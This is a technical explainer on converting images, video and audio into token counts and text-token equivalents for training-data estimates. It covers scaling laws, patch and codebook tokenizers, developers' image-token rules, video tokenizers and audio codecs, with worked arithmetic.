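# Converting images, video and audio into token counts and information-equivalent measures

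## What a token count measures

Developers of AI language models count their training data in tokens. A token is one unit of the sequence that a model processes. In text it is usually a word or a piece of a word, in an image a small square of pixels, and in a recording a short slice of sound. The unit comes from text, where different models' counts agree fairly well. They agree much less for images, video and audio, because the count depends on choices made by whoever built the model and whoever saved the file. To put all these kinds of data on one scale, researchers multiply the number of images, or seconds of video or audio, by a conversion factor, the number of text tokens they take each to be worth. The result is in text-token equivalents.

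### Tokens, vocabulary and loss

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The most common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes or characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the list of units, called the vocabulary, reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and its tokenizer turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. Some tokenizers for images and sound also pick each token from a fixed list, called a codebook.

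At each position in a text, a language model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

loss = −log p(next token | all tokens before it)

The loss is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to all 50,257 entries has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

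An epoch is one pass of training over the whole dataset (Epoch AI, which appears below, is a research institute). A model trained for four epochs on a dataset of 1 trillion tokens sees 4 trillion tokens, so the size of a dataset and the number of tokens seen in training can differ considerably.

### Why the size of the training set matters

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

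L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited model size and data. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model and B/D^β the penalty for finite data. If D stands still, no increase in N can remove the last term, which is the reason a shortage of data would hold models back.

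Data also cost computation. Kaplan and colleagues count about 2 operations per parameter when a token passes forward through the model, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token, and the compute for a whole training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a given C, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the split with the lowest loss and found that N and D should grow at the same rate. They estimated the best token count at 20.2 billion for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion for one with 10 billion. This ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they used to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion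 tokens. Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Under the rule N equals D/20, and the compute formula becomes C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D². Ten times the data goes with a hundred times the compute. Turned round, a forecast of compute yields a forecast of data, and this is one of the two methods by which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, project the demand for training data. (Theirs is an Epoch AI paper, and the figures here come from its 2024 revision.)

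The rule is much less firm than its frequent use suggests. Every training run behind it stayed below one epoch, so it doesn't cover repeated data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work that found a lower optimal ratio for higher-quality data. Developers also often depart from the rule on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues put the training set of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

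### How stable the text token is

Villalobos and colleagues measured text in tokens rather than words or bytes, and they checked in an appendix whether the choice of tokenizer matters. On 1,000 random web pages, three older tokenizers averaged 621, 645 and 653 tokens per page, a spread of about 5%. Across all the tokenizers and texts they tried, a token averaged between 2 and 5 characters. Much of that range comes from the kind of text. GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 4.15 characters per token on books, 2.53 on program code and 2.22 on mathematics problems. Newer tokenizers differ more from one another on code, ranging from 2.88 to 3.78 characters per token.

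A text token is stable to within a factor of about two, and much more stable than that for ordinary English, but its size still depends on how the tokenizer was designed. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes 988 models trained with average token sizes from 1 to 12 bytes. The best ratio of data to model size stayed nearly constant when measured in bytes, at about 60 bytes per parameter, but varied when measured in tokens. Sixty bytes is about 13 tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token on English, and about 10 tokens with a tokenizer that allows units of several words and averages 6.16 bytes. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore depends in part on a particular tokenizer. For text, counting bytes instead easily avoids this problem.

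That remedy fails for pictures and sound because, as Villalobos and colleagues point out, their size in bytes can vary by orders of magnitude with the compression method. A written sentence consists of separate symbols that are the same in every copy, whereas the number of pixels in a photograph, even before compression, depends on the camera and the size at which the image is saved. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well models read text from images, reports that an image of 896 by 896 pixels takes 1,024 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. Halving the image's width and height reduces the Qwen2.5-VL count to 256, although the scene is the same.

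Sound has a similar problem in time. A speech wave is continuous, with no marks between words, and *DP-Parse* (2022), which presents a way to find word boundaries in raw speech, notes that the number of possible cutting points is large. According to *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* (2022), units that a program derives from the sound itself tend to be smaller than phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, so a single unit is unlikely to carry meaning. The same paper warns against using perplexity, a standard score calculated from the loss per token, to compare models with very different units, because the score changes with unit size in complicated ways. One therefore cannot simply divide the loss per token on speech by the loss per token on text to get a conversion factor.

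### Three questions behind one number

People use token counts to answer three questions: how much computation the data require, how many bits they contain, and how much a model learns from them.

A token count measures computation well, because the factor of 6 operations per parameter per token is the same whether the token represents part of a word or part of an image. But it leaves out some work done before the language model receives any tokens. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which a separate image encoder of 675 million parameters first processes each picture. The encoder is a small addition to a language model of 72 billion parameters, but a substantial one to the smallest, which has 1.5 billion.

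The number of bits is harder to determine. If a tokenizer picks each token from a codebook of K entries, one token can carry at most log2 K bits, a limit called the token capacity. It is about 15.6 bits for the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues and about 17 bits for the 128,000 entries of the Llama 3 tokenizer. The information that tokens actually carry is their entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the data once everything predictable in it has been used. Entropy can be far below capacity. Many image tokens have no capacity in this sense because they don't come from a codebook. The models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) take in each image patch as a list of continuous numbers, yet the paper counts its image-and-text data as 75 billion tokens, alongside 250 billion tokens of plain text.

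The amount a model learns is yet another quantity. Three example sequences of 1,000 tokens each illustrate the difference. They all use a codebook of four entries, A, B, C and D, so each token has a capacity of 2 bits.

| Sequence | Capacity | Entropy | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at every place | 2,000 bits | 0 bits | That the next token is A |
| A random draw at every place | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | Nothing |
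| Random draws at odd places; at even places, the partner of the token before (C after A, A after B, D after C, B after D) | 2,000 bits | 1,000 bits | The table of partners, which cuts the loss from 2 bits per token to 1 |

The sequences have the same token count and the same capacity. The random sequence has the highest entropy but contains nothing to learn. The sequence with the table of partners has half as much entropy and is the only one that contains a substantial rule. The rule's usefulness depends on whether it also appears in other data.

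*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise for real data. It splits the information in a dataset into a random part and a part, called epiplexity, that an observer with limited computing power can learn as structure. A plain colour gradient has little of either, pictures of animals have structure, and the same pictures with their pixels shuffled have high entropy but nothing to learn. Of the three datasets it measures, a collection of small images has the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of its information is random, such as the exact values of pixels. Web text has the most epiplexity, ahead of chess games. This ranking is more interesting than the 99% figure, which was measured with models of at most 160 million parameters and should not be carried over to large models that read image patches. *Local Compositional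 Complexity* (2025) finds much the same for sound using a different measure. Random noise takes many bits to describe, nearly all of them meaningless, while human speech scores highest for meaningful content.

A simple compression test can miss structure. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) reports that Huffman coding, which gives short codes to frequent entries, shortens text tokens a great deal but image tokens hardly at all. Huffman coding would not shorten the sequence with the table of partners either, because the four entries there are about equally frequent and the regularity is in their order.

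### Tokens that a model reads and tokens that it predicts

Reports of training runs often add together tokens that the model only reads and tokens that it is trained to predict. Wang and colleagues report a total of 1.4 trillion tokens for the pre-training of Qwen2-VL, which includes image and text tokens, but the loss was computed only on the text tokens. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes the same practice for a corpus of about 250 billion tokens, and in its conversation samples only the response tokens count towards the loss. *More Than Seeing* (2026) also computes the loss only on text tokens, though its models learn from images and text together from the start instead of adding vision to a finished language model.

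Tokens that a model only reads still take computation, and they still affect what it learns, since the model has to find whatever in the picture helps it predict the words. But a detail that doesn't help predict any word has no effect on the loss. In a small experiment, *WM-VLM* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on Tetris puzzles whose worked solutions include an intermediate picture. With the pictures left in, accuracy on puzzles like those in training peaked at 30.0%. Replacing each picture with a single placeholder token reduced the token count and raised the peak to 49.5%. A likely reason is that the model cannot draw such pictures itself when it solves a new puzzle.

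Other models do predict their image tokens. *Emu3.5* (2025) draws them from a codebook and trains on them with the same loss as on words, but at half the weight so that images don't dominate the training. The models in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) predict images with a different loss, flow matching, which trains the model to turn noise into an image step by step. A trillion image tokens would therefore provide a different amount of training signal in each of these designs. In Qwen2-VL, none of that signal would come from predicting the images.

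### Why projections need a conversion factor

A projection of data exhaustion compares the demand for training data with the stock, the total amount that exists and could be used. Demand is measured in text tokens because the records of past training sets and the Chinchilla rule both use that unit. The stock of text is easy to express in tokens too. Images are counted individually and video in seconds, so both need a conversion rate to tokens before they can be added to the stock.

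The token counts of existing vision models vary with the model and the size of the image, and they track computation best. A projection of when training data will run out needs to estimate how much further models could improve by learning from the data that remain. Even for text, Villalobos and colleagues accept that the literal number of tokens may not be what matters, and they correct their stock for quality and repeated epochs. For images and video, a single factor for converting them to tokens has to account for much of this, so the result depends on whether the person choosing the factor wants to measure computation, bits or learning.

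## How images and video are turned into tokens

Nearly every vision model divides a picture into a grid of small squares and produces one token for each square or small group of squares. The token count therefore depends on how many pixels the picture has and how large the squares are. Developers choose the size of the squares, and they often set the number of pixels too by shrinking large pictures first. For video, they also choose how many frames per second to keep.

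### Patches

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, presented the Vision Transformer, from which the standard method comes. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every item in its input sequence with every other item. If each pixel were an item, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would be a sequence of 50,176 items, with about 2.5 billion pairs to compare. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used square patches as the items instead. For an image of height H and width W and patches with sides of P pixels, the number of patches is

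N = H × W / P²

Dividing a 224 by 224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 50,176 / 256 = 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14. This reduces the number of pairs from about 2.5 billion between pixels to 38,416 between patches.

A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels consists of 768 numbers, since each pixel has one value for red, one for green and one for blue. The model multiplies these numbers by a matrix learned in training to produce a new list of numbers that represents the patch, much as a list of numbers represents each text token inside a language model. The model then adds another learned list that marks the patch's place in the picture. These tokens are continuous and don't come from a codebook.

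Halving the side length of the patches quadruples the number of patches, and so does doubling the height and width of the image. For their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their models a final round of training on larger versions of the images. For one model, they used images of 512 by 512 pixels split into 16-pixel patches, which gives 1,024 patches per image. For another, they used images of 518 by 518 pixels and 14-pixel patches, which gives 1,369.

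### Merging patches and cutting images into tiles

Small patches preserve fine detail such as print, but they produce long sequences for the language model, which is often much larger than the image encoder. Many developers therefore encode small patches and merge the encoder's output before passing it to the language model. In Wang and colleagues' Qwen2-VL, the encoder uses 14-pixel patches, and a small network then combines each block of two by two patches into one token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels.

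*VTCBench* gives two token counts for an image of 896 by 896 pixels, and the same arithmetic explains both. In Qwen2.5-VL, one token also covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the image becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. In Qwen3-VL, one token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the image becomes 28 × 28 = 784 tokens. Merging saves work only in the language model. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL still has to process all 4,096 original patches.

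Developers can change this setting greatly between versions of a model. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on an earlier generation of Google's models, Google trained them to perform "competitively" (which could still mean some loss of accuracy) with 66 tokens per video frame instead of 258. This increased the amount of video that fits into a 1-million-token input from one hour to about three. Both 66 and 258 are two more than a square (8 × 8 and 16 × 16), so the model probably merges 2 × 2 blocks of tokens and adds two markers per frame.

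An encoder built for images of one fixed size can't process a large page in one piece, so the developer cuts the page into tiles of that size, which the encoder processes one at a time. OpenAI still counts tiles for some of its models, including GPT-5.1. It first shrinks the image, if necessary, to fit into a square of 2,048 pixels, then shrinks it again if the shorter side is over 768 pixels. It counts 140 tokens for each 512-pixel square needed to cover the result, plus a base of 70 tokens.

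A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is scaled down to 768 by 768, needs four tiles and uses 4 × 140 + 70 = 630 tokens. The total jumps whenever an image needs another tile. An image of 512 by 512 pixels fits into one tile and uses 210 tokens, while an image one pixel wider needs two tiles and uses 350.

### Tokens from a codebook

Continuous patches suit models that only read images. A model that generates images one token at a time, as language models generate text, needs a finite set of tokens to choose from. A discrete tokenizer provides this set as a codebook of numbered entries. The tokenizer's encoder reduces the image to a coarse grid with a list of numbers in each cell. The tokenizer then replaces each list with a codebook entry, typically the most similar one, and outputs that entry's index. A decoder turns the entries back into pixels. Developers train the encoder, codebook and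 decoder together so that the restored image resembles the original, then train the language model on the indices.

Meta's Chameleon (2024) turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, according to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which presents a more efficient version of the model. Each token therefore covers 16 by 16 pixels and can carry at most 13 bits. The 8,192 entries are part of the same 65,536-entry vocabulary as the pieces of words, so the model can continue a text with an image or an image with a text. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024), which measures how fast such models run, also reports 1,024 tokens for each image that Chameleon generates.

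The number 1,024 follows from the size to which Meta scaled its images. The tokenizer in LlamaGen, an image generator, also reduces height and width by a factor of 16, but *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* lists its input size as 256 by 256 pixels, so the same photograph becomes 256 tokens. LlamaGen's codebook, with 16,384 entries, is twice as large as Meta's, but that adds only one bit to the capacity of each token, far too little to make up for having a quarter as many tokens.

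The number of tokens per image can change within a single training run. *Emu3.5*, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), describes a tokenizer that also reduces height and width by a factor of 16 and has 131,072 entries in its codebook. BAAI limited images to the area of a 512-pixel square, or 1,024 tokens, in the first stage of training. In the second stage, it allowed up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or 4,096 tokens, so the same large photograph could produce four times as many tokens.

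The same number of tokens can produce images with different numbers of pixels. BAAI offers an optional decoder that turns the same tokens into an image with twice the width and height. The tokens contain no more information, so the additional detail must come from what the decoder learned in training.

### Video

A video is a series of still images, commonly 24 or more per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly alike. Models that answer questions about video therefore usually read only some of the frames. The simplest method picks frames at a fixed rate and treats each one as an image:

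tokens per second = frames kept per second × tokens per frame

Google's Gemini models keep one frame per second of video in their standard mode. Google's developer guide *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per frame as the default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 and 280 as the high setting, so a second of video counts as 70 or 280 tokens, excluding its sound. In the previous generation, it counted as 66 or 258. A still image in the current models gets 1,120 tokens by default, sixteen times as many as a video frame at the default setting. Google considers 70 tokens per frame sufficient for most descriptions of scenes and actions, and recommends 280 only when the model has to read dense text or small details.

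A fixed frame rate wastes tokens on shots in which nothing changes. To prepare videos for Emu3.5, BAAI used a program to find the cuts between scenes, then took only the middle frame of each short scene and frames at regular intervals from longer ones. This produced an average of 0.27 frames per second, or about 276 tokens per second at 1,024 tokens per frame. *Emu3.5* reports that this method kept the essential content better than uniform sampling did. For another part of the data, short clips with written descriptions, BAAI used one frame per second. At the same frame size, that is 1,024 tokens per second, almost four times the average rate for the first set.

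Google has also introduced an "agentic" mode, in which the model moves along the timeline and loads only the frames, sound and transcript it needs. The token count then depends on the question as well as the video, so there is no fixed rate per second.

A model that has to generate smooth motion can't skip most of the frames. Some video tokenizers therefore keep every frame and compress along the time axis as well. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) presents a set of them, which the chip maker NVIDIA built for models that simulate the surroundings of robots and cars. A label such as 8 × 16 × 16 gives the compression: 8 along the time axis and 16 each in height and width. One token then represents a block of 8 frames by 16 by 16 pixels. For compression t in time and s in each direction of the image, the rate is

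tokens per second = (frames per second / t) × (H / s) × (W / s)

The 8 × 16 × 16 tokenizer turns a video of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames per second into 3 time steps per second, each with 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens, for a total of 10,800 tokens per second. NVIDIA's finest-grained video tokenizer, 4 × 8 × 8, produces 6 time steps per second of 14,400 tokens each, or 86,400 tokens per second. The first frame of a video gets its own time step, which makes almost no difference to the total for a long video.

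NVIDIA made both continuous and discrete versions of its tokenizer. At the same compression they produce the same number of tokens, but a continuous token is a list of 16 numbers and a discrete token is one of 64,000 possible values. The discrete version reduces each block to six numbers, then rounds each of three to one of 8 levels and each of the other three to one of 5. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 64,000 combinations without a learned codebook.

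Using fewer tokens makes the reconstructed video less accurate. On DAVIS, a set of test videos, the first series of discrete tokenizers restored the frames with a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.81 decibels at 4 × 8 × 8 and 25.09 decibels at 8 × 16 × 16. The second setting uses an eighth of the tokens, and its squared error per pixel is about 2.4 times as large. The extra error would probably make small print hard to read, but viewers should still be able to follow the general course of events in a scene.

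Every term in these formulas is a choice, except the video's length in seconds. The developer picks the compression and the number of frames to keep. Whoever saved the file picked its height, width and frame rate, but the developer can change those before converting the file to tokens.

### The developers' current rules

The three developers in the table below publish rules for calculating the token count of an image. Their guides are undated, so the last column gives the newest model each guide covers and that model's release month.

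| Developer and models | One image | Video | Upper limit for an image | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 3 and 4 | 1,120 tokens by default; 280, 560 or 2,240 at other settings | 70 tokens per frame by default, 280 at the high setting | 2,240 tokens | September 2026 or later (Gemini 4) |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Patches of 32 × 32 pixels, times 1.2 | No rate for video | 30,000 patches by default; 2,500 at the high setting | September 2026 or later (GPT-6 Astra) |
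| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 | 70 tokens plus 140 per tile of 512 × 512 pixels | No rate for video | Set by shrinking the image first | As for GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic: Claude 4.7 and later | Patches of 28 × 28 pixels | No rate for video | 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side | September 2026 or later (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Anthropic: other Claude models | Patches of 28 × 28 pixels | No rate for video | 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels on the longer side | As for Claude 4.7 |

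Google's figures are approximate maximums for an image at each setting. An earlier edition of the guide, which covered only Gemini 3, has the same figures for images and video. OpenAI and Anthropic count a partly filled patch at the edge of an image as a whole patch. For example, an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is 35.7 Anthropic patches wide and high, so it uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens.

Anthropic shrinks any image that exceeds its token or side-length limit to the largest size that satisfies both. A 4K frame (3,840 × 2,160 pixels) therefore takes 4,784 tokens on the newest Claude models and 1,560 on the older ones, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to image inputs. GPT-6 Astra accepts the same frame at full size by default, and the formula gives 120 × 68 patches and 9,792 tokens. Gemini 4 uses 1,120 tokens for it. For large images, the limits affect the count more than the patch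 size does.

Users need these rules to work out what a request will cost and whether it will fit in the context window, the maximum length of a model's input. The rules may not match how developers counted images in training, and a few are clearly for billing. OpenAI, for example, starts from the same 32-pixel patches but multiplies their number by 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra, 1.62 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.46 for GPT-4.1 nano.

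GPT-4o mini is a more extreme case. OpenAI counts a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photograph as 765 tokens for GPT-4o and 25,501 tokens for GPT-4o mini, although the resizing and the number of tiles are the same for both. OpenAI probably adjusted the count so that images wouldn't become too cheap at the smaller model's low price per token, since it's hard to believe that this model really processes 33 times as many tokens.

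The rules also change over time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told users to divide the number of pixels by 750, which gives 1,398 tokens for the same photograph, compared with 1,369 under the current patch rule. The maximum per image has changed much more, rising from about 1,600 tokens to 4,784. Anyone who takes a conversion factor from a developer's documentation should note the model and the date.

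### One photograph and one video

The next table illustrates the differences with a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and a ten-minute video. The video has frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 24 per second, or 14,400 frames in total. The OpenAI and Anthropic guides cover only still images, so for their models the table assumes that a user picks one frame per second and sends 600 separate images, the most Anthropic accepts in one request to models with a large context window. The video figures exclude sound.

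| Scheme | Photograph | Ten-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4, default settings | 1,120 | 42,000 |
| GPT-5.1, tiles | 630 | 546,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default settings | 1,229 | 662,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,369 | 717,600 |
| Chameleon's tokenizer | 1,024 | not a video model |
| Emu3.5, first stage of training | 1,024 | about 166,000 |
| Cosmos, 8 × 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 6,480,000 |
| Cosmos, 4 × 8 × 8 | 16,384 | 51,840,000 |

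The photograph's counts follow from the rules above. For GPT-6 Astra, the image is 32 patches wide and 32 high, and 1,024 × 1.2 rounds up to 1,229, which matches OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*. For Claude, each side is 36.6 patches long, which rounds up to give a count of 37 × 37. Chameleon's tokenizer and the first stage of Emu3.5 both require shrinking the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels first. NVIDIA's video tokenizers are also designed to accept a single image, but it has no neighbouring frames to share tokens with, so it needs 64 × 64 tokens at a compression of 16 and 128 × 128 at a compression of 8.

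Gemini's count for the video is 600 frames × 70 tokens. On GPT-6 Astra, a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels takes 920 patches (40 × 23), which count as 1,104 tokens. The same frame takes 1,196 tokens on Claude (46 × 26 patches) and 910 tokens on GPT-5.1 (six tiles). The Emu3.5 figure assumes the video has the average number of selected frames, 0.27 × 600 = 162, and that each uses the full 1,024 tokens.

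The largest token count is 26 times the smallest for the photograph and about 1,234 times the smallest for the video. At the 1.4 tokens per word that Kaplan and colleagues found for web text, the ten-minute video has as many tokens as about 30,000 words under Gemini's default setting and about 37 million words under the finest Cosmos tokenizer.

The newest models from the three commercial developers use similar numbers of tokens for the photograph, from 1,120 to 1,369. That agreement would be a weak basis for a conversion factor because it depends on the photograph's size and the models' settings, and it doesn't extend to video. The same three models' counts differ by a factor of almost nine for the 4K frame and by a factor of 17 for video. Gemini 4 uses 280 tokens for the photograph at its lowest setting and 2,240 at its highest. GPT-6 Astra uses 308 at its low setting, which first shrinks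 the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels.

The 1,234-fold gap is the product of two factors. The Cosmos tokenizer produces six time steps per second while Gemini reads one frame, a factor of 6. Each Cosmos time step has 14,400 tokens while each Gemini frame has 70, a factor of about 206. Most of the gap therefore comes from detail within the picture rather than the number of frames. NVIDIA's decoder must rebuild the video from the tokens, down to the texture of a road surface, whereas Gemini needs only enough information from the frames to answer a question in words.

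### How developers report visual training data

Reports on training runs use several units for visual data, and some combine text and images in one total. Lin and colleagues put Chameleon's training at about 10 trillion "mixed-modal" tokens, which included text, program code and images. The model learned to predict all three. Each image contributed 1,024 tokens regardless of its original size, so even if all 10 trillion had been image tokens, they would have represented fewer than 10 billion images. The actual number of images must be lower, but it can't be calculated from the total alone.

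*Emu3.5* has a more detailed account. BAAI reports 10.3 trillion tokens for the first stage of training and 3.5 trillion for the second. It also lists how often the training program drew on each kind of data:

| Kind of data | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with transcripts | 55% | 55% |
| Text only | 20% | 18% |
| Images with descriptions | 20% | 16% |
| Short clips with descriptions | 5% | 8% |
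| Image editing and similar | 0% | 3% |

If these percentages are shares of tokens, text-only data made up about 2.7 trillion of the 13.8 trillion. The other 11 trillion include text tokens from the transcripts and descriptions as well as visual tokens. BAAI converted the speech in the videos to text, so the sound contributes only text tokens.

The total of 13.8 trillion counts all tokens processed in training, including padding and repeats, so the underlying dataset contains fewer distinct tokens. Each stage total equals the number of training steps times the number of sequences per step times the maximum sequence length of 32,768 tokens. In the second stage BAAI padded short sequences with empty tokens, so the 3.5 trillion must include some padding. The collection of images with descriptions contains about 500 million images, or about 0.5 trillion image tokens at the first-stage limit of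 1,024 per image. Its 20% share of the first stage is about 2 trillion tokens, so even with long descriptions, the model must have seen many of these images more than once.

BAAI also reports that the video collection contains about 63 million videos with an average length of 6.5 minutes, or roughly 790 years of footage. At 0.27 frames per second, those 24.6 billion seconds yield about 6.6 billion frames, or 6.8 trillion tokens at 1,024 tokens per frame. Videos with transcripts account for about 5.7 trillion tokens of the first stage if the percentages are shares of tokens. Given that BAAI filtered out some of the videos, the two totals are close enough to suggest that the first stage went through the collection about once.

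*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* reports that NVIDIA collected about 20 million hours of raw video and extracted about 100 million clips for the main training and about 10 million for fine-tuning, which is later training on selected data. The clips last between 2 and 60 seconds, so the 100 million used for the main training total between 56,000 and 1.7 million hours, or at most about 8% of the raw video. NVIDIA discarded so much because a significant part of the collection was repetitive or not useful for learning how the physical world behaves.

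Hours don't depend on a tokenizer, but the 20 million hours describe what NVIDIA collected, and its models trained on far less. At the 10,800 tokens per second calculated above for the 8 × 16 × 16 tokenizer, the training clips would amount to between 2 and 65 trillion tokens and the raw collection to about 780 trillion. Taking the 20 million hours as the size of the training set would overestimate it by a factor of at least 12.

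Some developers don't publish the amount of training data they used. *Gemini 2.5* lists images, audio and video alongside web pages and code, and gives the date when Google stopped collecting data, but it gives no total in tokens, hours or images. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports 75 billion image-and-text tokens, but these include continuous patches. Adding them to Chameleon's tokens would combine two kinds of token that have little in common beyond the computation they require.

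The same footage can produce very different token totals depending on how the tokens are counted. BAAI's 790 years of video come to about 1.7 trillion tokens at Gemini's default of 70 per second and 6.8 trillion at BAAI's own average rate. If all of it were in the same format as the ten-minute example, the 8 × 16 × 16 Cosmos tokenizer would produce about 265 trillion tokens, almost 18 times the 15 trillion text tokens in Llama 3's training set.

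## How audio is turned into tokens

The video counts in the previous section exclude sound. A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that describe the sound wave at regular intervals, often 16,000 or 24,000 times per second. That is too many for a language model to process one by one, so developers shorten the sequence in one of three ways. They can transcribe the speech and keep only the text, run the recording through an encoder that produces continuous tokens, or use a neural codec, whose tokens come from codebooks. One second of English speech becomes 3 or 4 tokens as text and up to 2,400 with the codecs described below.

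### Transcripts

The simplest method is to transcribe speech with a speech recognition program and then split the transcript into tokens with an ordinary text tokenizer. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of around 3 to 4 text tokens per second of English speech. The paper presents a spoken conversation model, also called Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai built to work directly with sound because transcripts lose so much information. A transcript omits emotion, accent and all non-speech sounds. It also does a poor job of capturing overlapping speech, which makes up 10 to 20% of the speaking time in conversations.

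The rate of 3 to 4 text tokens per second holds only for English and for tokenizers designed for it. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) describes a Hindi version of Moshi. Its developers had to replace the text tokenizer, which didn't cover the Devanagari script, but kept Moshi's audio codec unchanged because it reproduced Hindi well enough. A codec produces the same number of tokens per second in any language.

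### Spectrograms

Models that analyse sound but don't generate it often start from a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that shows how strong the sound is at each pitch and moment. To make one, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the strength of each frequency band in every window. For a network that recognises speakers, *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) used 64 frequency bands and 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. Each window gives one frame of 64 numbers, so there are 100 frames per second.

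An encoder then processes the frames and usually merges neighbouring ones, much as image encoders merge patches:

tokens per second = spectrogram frames per second / frames merged into one token

If the encoder merges four frames at a time, 100 frames per second become 25 tokens per second. w2v-BERT, a speech encoder that Borsos and colleagues used for another part of their system, produces tokens at this rate, each containing 1,024 numbers. The tokens are continuous, like image patches.

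As with images, continuous tokens are less suitable for generation. *WavTokenizer* (Ji, Jiang et al., 2024) notes that many multimodal models therefore process audio input with an encoder like the one in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but generate audio with a codec. In such a model, a second of sound has different token counts as input and output.

### Neural codecs and residual vector quantization

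A neural codec works like the discrete image tokenizers in the previous section, but its encoder produces a series of frames in time instead of a grid. Each frame is a list of numbers, which the quantizer replaces with codebook entries. Sound codecs commonly use several codebooks per frame. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), which presents a codec of the same name, explains why.

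SoundStream's encoder turns 24,000 samples per second into 75 frames per second. At a target of 6,000 bits per second, each frame has 80 bits. A single codebook would need 2^80 entries to use them all, or about 1.2 trillion trillion, which no computer could store. Zeghidour and colleagues solve this with residual vector quantization:

1. The quantizer finds the entry in the first codebook that is closest to the frame and records its index.
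2. It subtracts this entry from the frame. The remainder, called the residual, is the error of the first choice.
3. It finds the entry in the second codebook that is closest to the residual, records its index and subtracts it in turn, which leaves a smaller error.
4. It continues until it has used every codebook. To restore the frame, the decoder adds up the chosen entries.

The same procedure works on a single number. Suppose the frame is 7.4 and the first codebook contains 0, 4, 8 and 12. The closest entry is 8, leaving an error of −0.6. If the second codebook contains −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the closest entry to the error is −0.5. The two entries add up to 7.5, which is off by 0.1. The two codebooks store 8 numbers but can express 16 different sums. Similarly, eight codebooks of 1,024 entries store 8,192 entries but can express 2^80 combinations.

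Each codebook adds one token per frame, so two formulas describe any codec of this type with codebooks of K entries:

tokens per second = frames per second × number of codebooks

bits per second = tokens per second × log2 K

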